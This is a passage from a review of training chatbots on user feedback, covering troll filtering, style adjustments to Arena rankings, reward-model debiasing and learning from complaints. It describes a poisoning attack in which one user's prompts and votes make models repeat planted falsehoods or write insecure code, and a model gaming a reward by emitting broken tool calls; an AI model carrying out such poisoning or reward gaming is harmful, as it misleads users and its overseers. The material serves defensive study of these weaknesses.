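The careless users in the last column gave random labels instead of reversed ones. Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly. But deleting all of a user's labels removed too much, since even trolls gave some correct ones. The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls, but only about half of the labels it removed were wrong. When every user was honest, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

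No filter helped against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtly unsafe messages, so the classifier could not learn that the trolls' labels were wrong.

The researchers also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Considering a user's other messages again made it easier to spot bad ones. However, this tested whether the approach could find rude or nonsensical messages, not false ratings.

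Most people rate rarely or never, so a company that wants to filter ratings by user will often have fewer labels per person than the ten in the simulation. If the company separates ratings from user IDs to protect privacy, as Anthropic does, it can't look at a user's record at all. The method also treats frequent disagreement as a sign of bad faith, so a doctor who keeps rejecting popular but outdated medical advice would look much like a troll.

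### Planting false claims with votes

A more determined attacker may want the chatbot to repeat a particular falsehood. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user with no special access could make small models do this using only prompts and votes. They trained their main model, which had 7 billion parameters, with KTO on a mixture of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback.

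With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 of them among about 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the malicious votes all move the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other things and doesn't counteract them. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that checked only such scores would miss the attack.

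The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually went back to what it had known before the attack, and it gave false answers only 16% of the time even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of answers to open-ended programming tasks after just 200 malicious examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The effect was also much smaller with DPO than with KTO.

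These were small models trained directly on a few thousand votes. A company that gives user feedback a small weight among several rewards should be harder to attack, and hundreds of similar votes from one account should be easy to notice. The company could also limit votes per account and remove near-duplicate prompts, although an attacker could open more accounts and vary the wording. Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and more robust training methods, but they didn't test any defences.

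*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes one such method, a version of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed preferences, including ones an attacker chose. According to the paper, earlier methods for training on a fixed dataset handled random errors or changes in the data but not deliberate attacks. It also cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need many of them. A defence against reversed labels covers only part of the problem, because the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* also wrote the prompts.

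### Biases that most raters share

Filters that compare people with one another can remove mistakes only if most people are right. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and three of them judge the pair independently. All three choose A 34.3% of the time and B 2.7% of the time. If a company keeps only unanimous choices, 93% of them favour A.

If A is the better reply and the 30% of people who chose the other one made a mistake, the filter has raised the share of correct labels from 70% to 93%. But if A is only more flattering and most people like flattery, the filter has strengthened that bias by the same amount. The votes are identical in both cases, so no filter that uses only the votes can distinguish them. Training a model on the ratings and removing those that disagree with it has the same weakness, because the model learns the majority's bias and the filter then removes ratings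 from people who don't share it.

Users' dislike of refusals seems to be a bias of this kind. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out what raters reward. These break a model's internal representation of text into features that people can often name. On LM Arena, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. However, general tests can miss excessive caution. WildReward's scores for chat, maths and coding barely changed even as it got much worse on harmless safety prompts.

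Relabelling worked because the developers applied a standard from outside the votes, namely that a chatbot should refuse harmful requests. Automatic methods can help uncover biases that nobody thought to look for, but someone still has to decide which are faults. Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while the annotators behind HH-RLHF and the participants in PRISM dislike them, and neither preference is a mistake that a filter should remove.

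It also matters whether a company corrects bad examples or just deletes them. Deleting unfair complaints about refusals removes the penalty for refusing, but gives the model no examples of correct refusals. Deletion can also create a loophole. The coding company Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, so its model could avoid a bad score by producing one.

Ratings influenced by length, layout or tone are often not wrong, so there is no label to correct. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to an accurate but padded explanation. If the company keeps the rating, training also rewards the padding, but deleting it would discard evidence that the explanation was good.

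## Can quality be separated from the other causes of a rating?

When a user rates an accurate but padded answer, a developer can try to estimate how much the accuracy and the padding each contributed to the rating, and train only on the part that reflects quality, instead of keeping or deleting the whole rating. Sites that rank chatbots by visitors' votes use a simple version of this method.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

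Chatbot Arena ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to its visitors' votes. Each model gets a strength, $\beta$, and the predicted chance that model A beats model B is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. In August of that year, LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running the site, added a method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it adds four terms to the formula:

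$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, bold phrases or lists, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes. The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers, so 20 words against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. The program estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together, then ranks the models by strength alone.

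Suppose model A usually writes three times as much as model B, and visitors cast 1,000 votes between them:

| | Votes | Length difference ($z_1$) | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is three times as long | 900 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Both answers are the same length | 100 | 0 | 43% |
| All votes | 1,000 | | 55.6% |

Without style control, A ranks first because it wins 55.6% of the votes, which puts its strength 0.22 above B's. With a term for length, the votes on equally long answers determine the difference in strength. A wins only 43% of those, so its strength is 0.28 below B's, and B ranks first. The length term, with $\gamma_1$ at about 1.1, accounts for the rest of A's success.

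The real ranking changed in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and emotional tone to these features.

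Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. The ranking uses choices people make during their own conversations, when the app occasionally offers a second answer from another model. This table shows how some models' ranks changed. Models can tie because a model's rank depends on how many others are clearly better.

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
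|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A model's rank can depend heavily on which factors are adjusted for. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking falls from second to seventh when Scale AI adjusts only for loading time, because people tended to choose answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that something unmeasured could also explain the pattern.

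The compar:IA data make the second explanation more plausible, because answers slowed by a busy server did not win more votes there. If the same is true on Showdown, people chose slow models for the content of their answers, and adjusting for loading time penalises models for reasoning that improved those answers. Scale AI also found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts.

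### What the length term includes

Li and colleagues acknowledge that in style control, as with the PRISM ratings, some of the measured effect of length may come from better content, such as a worked explanation of a reasoning problem. Arena, as the site is now called, gives a similar warning about emotional tone, since positive answers may also be better.

Two explanations fit the 1,000 votes in the example. A may be a weaker model that pads its answers. Or A may write briefly only when it knows little about a subject, and its usual long answers may win because they contain more useful information. In that case, A is the better model for most questions, and the original ranking was right.

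The problem can be written in two lines. Suppose the log-odds of approval depend on an answer's quality and its length, and quality itself tends to rise with length:

$$\text{approval} = \text{quality} + \gamma \cdot \text{length}$$

$$\text{quality} = \delta \cdot \text{length} + \text{everything else}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the undeserved bonus for length, and $\delta$ is the real improvement that tends to come with length. If nobody measures quality, a regression of approval on length estimates $\gamma + \delta$. An estimate of 0.8 per 100 words could be all bias, all useful content, or a mix such as 0.3 bias and 0.5 useful content. More ratings make the estimate more precise but don't show how to divide it between $\gamma$ and $\delta$.

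Measuring quality independently of the ratings helps separate it from their other causes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a study of 105 models, included judgements of each answer's accuracy as well as its style. Models with higher benchmark scores were more popular with users, but this link weakened by about half once the analysis accounted for the characteristics of their answers. Better models therefore seem to owe part of their popularity to more accurate and better formatted answers. An adjustment that removed the whole effect of formatting could penalise them for formatting their answers well.

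A ranking site can publish adjusted and unadjusted versions of its ranking and let readers choose, but a company training a chatbot has to decide which differences between responses to reward. A mistaken adjustment therefore changes what the chatbot writes.

### A separate score for length

*ODIN* (2024) describes an early attempt to build this separation into the reward model. Instead of a single number, ODIN's final layer outputs two, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Their sum has to predict which answer people preferred:

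$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\big(r_Q(y_w) + r_L(y_w)\big) - \big(r_Q(y_l) + r_L(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This formula alone wouldn't separate the two scores, because any division with the same sum predicts the same preferences. Training therefore adds another penalty:

$$L_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

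The correlation $\rho$ is calculated across a batch of answers. The penalty is smallest when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the chatbot on the quality score.

The researchers trained chatbots with many settings and compared the quality of their answers at each average length, mainly using LLM judges. At the same length, chatbots trained with ODIN generally beat those trained with an ordinary reward model, including ones trained with a penalty for long answers. ODIN's reward had almost no correlation with length.

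But useful content may explain some of the correlation between length and approval. If approval rises by 0.8 per 100 words, and 0.5 of that comes from useful content, a perfect correction would leave the 0.5. ODIN's penalty pushes the correlation between its quality score and length towards zero, so a chatbot trained on that score gets too little reward for adding a useful step to its instructions.

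### Changing a finished reward model

A developer may find a new bias in a reward model only after training it, and retraining takes a lot of compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) proposes a method called CIRM to correct bias without retraining. Each time the reward model scores an answer, CIRM changes the activity of selected neurons, the small numerical units inside the network, without changing the trained weights.

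The researchers measured five features in 500 examples: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and how many words an answer shares with the prompt. They looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values from the examples. The goal is to score every answer as if it had the same typical amount of each feature. CIRM changed 1.7% of the neurons in a reward model with 2 billion parameters and under 0.1% in one with 7 billion.

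In one of the paper's examples, a long, well-formatted answer falsely claims that leaves change colour because trees release a special "autumn hormone", while a short answer gives the correct explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model originally scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. With CIRM, it scored the correct answer higher, at −3.06 against −3.13.

The effect on standard tests was small. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the correct answer has the more attractive style, and a hard part, where the incorrect answer does. Shinoda and colleagues compared CIRM with length regression, which estimates how the score typically changes with length and subtracts that change from the score.

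| Reward model | Correction | Easy part | Hard part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| | Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| | Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Neither correction improved overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Length regression mostly moved errors from the hard part to the easy part, leaving the larger reward model much more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one. CIRM avoided that problem largely because it changed so little. The researchers suggest that it did not improve the larger model's accuracy on the hard part because their settings changed too few of the model's neurons.

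They also used the corrected reward models to choose training examples for two chatbots, which they tested on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model. CIRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points in all four combinations of chatbot and reward model. A simple length penalty raised that rate more in every case, but lowered the ordinary win rate. An LLM judge may share the reward models' biases, as Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge, so neither win rate measures only quality.

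Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, report larger improvements. Their method changes only the last step of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the answer:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. BiasReducer first learns to detect attributes such as length, confidence, sycophancy and emoji use in $h$. It learns from natural differences between answers and from deliberate rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of the same answer. Next, it calculates $C$, the direction in which $h$ tends to change as an attribute increases, and reduces the reward's dependence on that direction:

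$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

The strength $\lambda$ is the value that changes the scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount. For a new set of answers, BiasReducer estimates which attributes affect the scores most and applies the corresponding changes. It does this without data on which answers people preferred.

This calculation can also remove real quality. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, one for length and one for accuracy, and the reward model gives each a weight of 1. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more accurate, $C$ might be (1, 0.5). With $\lambda$ at 1, the new weights are −0.2 for length and 0.4 for accuracy. The score no longer correlates with length, but accuracy has less than half its original weight. The limit on lost accuracy should prevent the worst cases, provided the validation data also favor accurate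 answers.

These are the average results across five reward models for the version that combines several changes. The last column gives the results for a method that trains the reward models further on data designed to reduce such biases.

| Test | Original | BiasReducer | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Arena votes where style conflicts with preference | 32.8% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
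| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.9% | 71.6% |

The second test uses real users' votes and shows the largest improvement of the three, 18 percentage points. But the resulting accuracy of 50.8% is about what guessing would give. The original reward models did much worse than guessing on these votes because they tended to choose the answer with the more attractive style. BiasReducer removed much of that tendency, but the models still couldn't predict what these voters preferred. All three tests also concentrate on cases where style is misleading, so they don't show how often the changes cause mistakes when the longer or better formatted answer is the better one.

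The training results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots on one reward model, once with the changes and once without, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. The original reward lengthened one chatbot's average answer from 274 words to 331, while the changed reward lengthened it only to 285. Quality was slightly higher with the changed reward (4.5 out of 10, up from 4.3). The other chatbot's answers averaged 291 words with the changed reward and 318 with the original, and quality was the same. Both chatbots also became less sycophantic with the changed reward.

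### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Two biases in a reward model can partly cancel out. Suppose a chatbot can give a careful answer or a blunt one, and the reward model gives undeserved bonuses for both length and confidence:

| | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Original reward | Reward without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer that mentions its uncertainty | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
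| Short answer that sounds certain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

When both biases are present, the better answer wins. If the developer removes only the length bonus, the confident but worse answer wins, even though a test for length bias would show that the correction worked.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is a general risk. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and each gives some information about quality. When a developer stops rewarding one of them, the others have more influence over which answers score highest, and training can push the chatbot towards those features instead.

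To test this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, by reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and repeated the training four times at each level.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
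| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training with a length penalty changed the chatbot's confidence and factual accuracy, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same and its sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages the chatbot from expressing doubt, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

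The reason factual accuracy fell by 15 percentage points is less clear, since confidence rose by only 0.04. The length penalty may also have made answers worse by discouraging the chatbot from working through a question first. Either explanation would be a reason to avoid a strong length penalty, but only a shift toward confidence would be bias substitution.

Shinoda and colleagues' results may include another example. With their smaller reward model, both the length penalty and length regression shortened one chatbot's answers, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 with the penalty and 0.62 with regression. With CIRM, it was 0.49. The increase didn't occur with the larger reward model, so it could be due to chance.

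Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections on five reward models, picking the best of several answers each time. Across a whole set of prompts, length regression lowered the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On a set of maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. Opposite biases on different prompts can average to nearly zero, but a chatbot trains on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

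The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), removes any length signal found inside the reward model. It made only small changes to several newer reward models that developers had already trained to avoid length bias, and some of those changes reduced an existing overcorrection. Automatically penalising length could therefore make such a model worse.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out these problems, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Their proof combines one reward model and one correction with four different starting chatbots. The fixed test gives the same results in all four cases, but training does not. One chatbot simply improves, one improves but picks up another bias, one picks up another bias without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. The outcome depends on which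 answers each chatbot tends to write, and the fixed test doesn't measure that.

The proof shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. To detect them, the researchers recommend training at least two different chatbots on the corrected reward, or having each pick the best of several answers. They recommend then checking true quality and several features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. BiasReducer, which came out later, measured quality, length and sycophancy after training, but its main training results don't cover confidence, the feature that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

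### Emojis that the reward model never saw

Hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will stop using it. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from their reward model's input, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

They blame the conversations used as training prompts. Language models tend to copy the style of earlier messages, so a chatbot that reads a conversation full of emojis is likely to add more. Their solution is to clean up the prompts as well as the reward. In related work, they removed overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from example answers and training prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

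Copying explains why emojis appeared, but it doesn't fully explain why they became more than twice as common during training, because the chatbot could already copy earlier messages at the start. Perhaps the reward model favoured cheerful wording, and the chatbot tends to use emojis when it writes cheerfully. Removing emojis from the reward model's input couldn't prevent that indirect effect. Nie and colleagues don't report a run with emojis also removed from the prompts, which would help to separate the two explanations.

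### A separate term for each user

Most of these methods compare two answers to the same prompt. Style control uses votes from users, as does one of BiasReducer's three tests. The tests of ODIN and CIRM used research datasets and relied heavily on LLM judges. None of these methods used thumbs ratings of single answers, which also depend on the rater's habits.

A developer can add those habits to the formula for a thumbs-up:

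$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) + a_u + b_u z\big)$$

The term $q(x,y)$ is the quality score for answer $y$ to conversation $x$, $a_u$ is the generosity of user $u$, $z$ is a feature such as length, and $b_u$ is how much that user likes that feature. Suppose generous users mostly ask about cooking and strict users mostly ask about law. Without $a_u$, the reward model would score cooking answers too high relative to law answers. Including $a_u$ makes a thumbs-up count for more when it comes from someone who rarely gives one.

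The drawback is that each user needs a fairly long rating history. If a developer estimates $a_u$ freely for every user, those who have given only thumbs-up or only thumbs-down, including everyone who has rated once, provide no information about quality, because generosity or strictness can explain all their ratings.

A common compromise is to start from the average user and move towards the individual's own record as ratings accumulate. Suppose 80% of ratings are thumbs-up on average, and individual users' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best weight for a user's own record after $n$ ratings is then

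$$\frac{n}{n+15}$$

After one rating, the user's own record gets a weight of 6%, and it takes 15 ratings to reach 50%.

Taste takes longer to estimate. Suppose $z$ measures length in standard deviations, and $b_u$ has a standard deviation of 0.3 across users. Even if the developer knows everything else in the formula, it takes about 70 ratings before a user's own record should count as much as the average taste. Someone who reacts to one message in a thousand would have to send 70,000 messages. Even on Scale AI's Showdown, where the app asks people to choose, about 60% of participants made three or fewer comparisons. The need for many ratings per user fits the PRISM results, where six conversations per person were too few to measure individual taste.

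Some preferences depend more on the question than on the person, which makes them easier to learn. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on average prompts, and 66% of the time on prompts that scored one standard deviation higher on one of the study's prompt measures. But preferences for tables varied much more between users than between prompts. A company with few ratings per user could therefore vary the value it places on length by prompt, and let users choose a setting for tables.

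User terms have the same weakness as style control. Someone who gives many thumbs-down may be hard to please, or may ask questions that the chatbot answers badly. In the second case, the reward model uses $a_u$ to attribute justified complaints to the user's rating habits, so it learns less about the chatbot's failures. Distinguishing these cases would require other people's ratings of answers to the same kinds of question.

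### Randomizing the delay or the layout

A company can get around some of these limits by changing the suspected cause experimentally. For example, it could delay a random sample of answers by ten seconds without changing their wording. Since the delayed answers and the rest would otherwise be alike, apart from chance, any difference in ratings beyond chance would be an effect of the delay.

In the earlier example of slow servers, the thorough answer scored 6.0 after a 20-second wait and the brief one 6.5 after 5 seconds. If the random delays lower scores by 1 point per 10 seconds, the company can add back 2 points for the thorough answer and 0.5 for the brief one. The corrected scores are 8 and 7, which match the answers' true quality and put the thorough one first. This assumes every second of waiting lowers the score by the same amount, so a real experiment would need delays of several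 lengths.

The company could also give the reward model the waiting time as an input during training, then set that input to the same value for every answer when training the chatbot. Random delays make this more reliable because waiting time no longer depends only on the answer's length and difficulty.

Randomizing layout, as in the headings test suggested earlier, is even easier, since nobody has to wait longer. Length is harder to randomize, because cutting an answer usually removes some of its content. A fair test would need pairs of answers with the same information, and someone would have to check that the shorter version hasn't lost anything useful.

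Such experiments need many answers when few people rate them. If 0.1% of answers get a heart, reliably detecting a change to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million answers in each group. That is feasible for Meta AI, where each chatbot in the heart experiment answered at least a million prompts, but not for a tool with a few hundred users. Deliberately delaying answers also annoys people, and some will leave.

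Li and colleagues planned randomized trials of length and formatting in 2024. The closest published example is compar:IA's random replay of stored answers, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng used to measure the effect of showing text all at once. There appears to be no published case of a company training a chatbot on ratings from such an experiment. BiasReducer uses deliberate rewrites, but people don't rate them, so they show how the reward model responds to length, not how users do.

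Even a perfect experiment on layout would show only how much headings or numbered steps raise ratings, not how much of that increase reflects a more useful answer. If a user gives a thumbs-up to numbered instructions for resetting her router, the company would also need to know whether the router worked afterwards.

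## Do users' words and actions make a better signal than ratings?

A user whose router still doesn't work after she follows a model's advice will probably say so in her next message, without being asked for a rating. A programmer who dislikes a suggested change deletes it. Developers can learn what went wrong from implicit signals like these, but not from a thumbs-down. However, someone has to interpret the signals, and people write and act for many reasons besides the quality of an answer.

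### Turning a complaint into a better answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in users' messages into five kinds. One of the researchers read 223 LMSYS conversations and found 101 examples of feedback, spread across about a third of them.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
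| Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

To find such messages in a large collection, a developer gives a language model each whole conversation and the five definitions, and asks it to copy out any feedback and name its kind. Without the earlier turns, a rephrased request looks like a new one. Mixtral, an open model, found 58 of the 101 examples but also flagged 76 other passages, many of them debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked, then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", and Mixtral counted the second question as a request for clarification.

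A newer model still made many mistakes, even with worked examples in its instructions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in their test conversations as praise, a complaint or neither. Only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints, and it identified 58% of the actual complaints.

A user's complaint can help to improve the answer that prompted it. Suppose a user asks for a chart of monthly sales, then writes "Could you label the y-axis?" In cases like this, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the request, the original answer and the complaint, and had it write the answer the user should have received. They then trained a chatbot to give that answer to the original request. The chatbot saw the request but not the complaint, so it had to learn to label axes without being told.

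### Does training on follow-up messages help?

In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 chose the trained version's answers over the original's in 78% of comparisons, and a human annotator chose them in 77%.

The original model had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have improved it. Training on the same number of random answers gave a win rate of 75%, as judged by GPT-4. Choosing answers that users had praised therefore added only about three percentage points. Adding complaints with KTO raised the win rate to 79%.

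In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of using the data. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, and had GPT-4 score them on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. WildBench has much longer and harder requests from real users, and its scores can be negative. These are the results for training data from WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
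|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on the original answers, with praise as good and complaints as bad | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for the last three rows. It was much better than the models in the logs, so most of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model. Comparing these three rows shows what the feedback added. Answers rewritten using the content of the complaints produced the best scores on MT-Bench and the worst of the three on WildBench. Training on LMSYS data gave similar results, except that Mistral scored slightly lower on MT-Bench with the rewritten answers (5.86) than with new answers to random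 requests (6.02).

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state explicitly what the user wants. A chatbot that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. The rewriting could also have limited the quality of GPT-4o-mini's answers, because the model started from a weak answer instead of writing its own.

Complaints also become outdated, because a newer model may do well on requests that a 2023 chatbot handled badly. That could explain why focusing on requests that drew complaints didn't help on WildBench, even when GPT-4o-mini answered them from scratch.

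### Is the judge at fault?

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's two answers to the same LMSYS request, one written using the user's complaint and one written from scratch. The answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was given the complaint, but only 19% when it wasn't. For WildChat, the figures were 44% and 9%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the reward model's input includes what the user later asked for.

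Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that feedback is useful and that LLM judges fail to detect the improvement it brings. They had two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), revise faulty answers with and without feedback.

In one experiment, the researchers took answers to 500 difficult requests and had Gemini make four faulty versions of each. One version reversed cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. Gemini also wrote short, casual complaints such as "Other way around, X causes Y." The other experiment used 1,000 real complaints that had passed the relevance filter described earlier.

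A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then evaluated the revisions in two roles. As a grader, it received the feedback and assessed whether each revision had addressed it. As a judge, it compared the two revisions without access to the feedback and chose the better one. The last column below covers only the cases where the grader found that the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision didn't.

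| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted faults, Qwen3-8B | 43–49% | 78–81% | 81% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The ranges are there because the paper gives two sets of figures for Qwen3-8B.

The results for real complaints are the least reliable, though they look like the strongest evidence against the judge. A model that has read a complaint will tend to write a revision that addresses it, and the grader rewards the revision for doing so, even if the complaint is mistaken. If a user wrongly insists that 1900 was a leap year, a revision that agrees with her counts as a fix, but a judge who never saw her complaint would be right to prefer the other answer.

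The grader was also unreliable on real complaints. Its agreement with a human annotator was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), though that figure comes from only 63 cases. The last column depends on two of the grader's verdicts being right, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes are probably the grader's.

The planted faults provide better evidence. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer, and the grader's agreement with humans was 0.81. Yet when only Gemini's revision with feedback had removed the fault, the judge preferred the faulty answer 39% of the time and called a tie another 6% of the time. A capable judge can evidently miss an error that a user would point out.

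Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models are worse at judging problems they can't fix themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions where only one had removed the fault. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. They also found that changes to tone and layout made up a larger share of the changes in revisions made without feedback, and the judge may have preferred these.

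However, the researchers didn't train any models, so their results don't overturn those of Liu and colleagues. GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and WildBench with the same instructions. If it simply undervalued what chatbots learn from complaints, the chatbots trained on complaints should have done badly on both tests, but they did well on MT-Bench. The judge may have missed more on WildBench because the requests were harder. Testing the trained chatbots on tasks a program can check would help settle the question.

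The planted faults also give a rough idea of how much words add to a thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the researchers varied how much the complaint revealed:

| What the feedback revealed | Increase in fixes, Gemini 3 Flash | Increase in fixes, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 3 points | 10 points |
| What the problem was | 6 points | 17 points |
| How to fix it | 9 points | 32 points |

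A reply like "Nope" carries about as much information as a thumbs-down. It gave both models about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. Many real complaints are also vague, so the advantage of words over ratings is probably smaller in practice than the bottom row suggests.

### Different updates for different feedback

A method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from a complaint without rewriting the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only YES or NO. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, once with the objection added to the input and once without it:

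$$a_i = \log \frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

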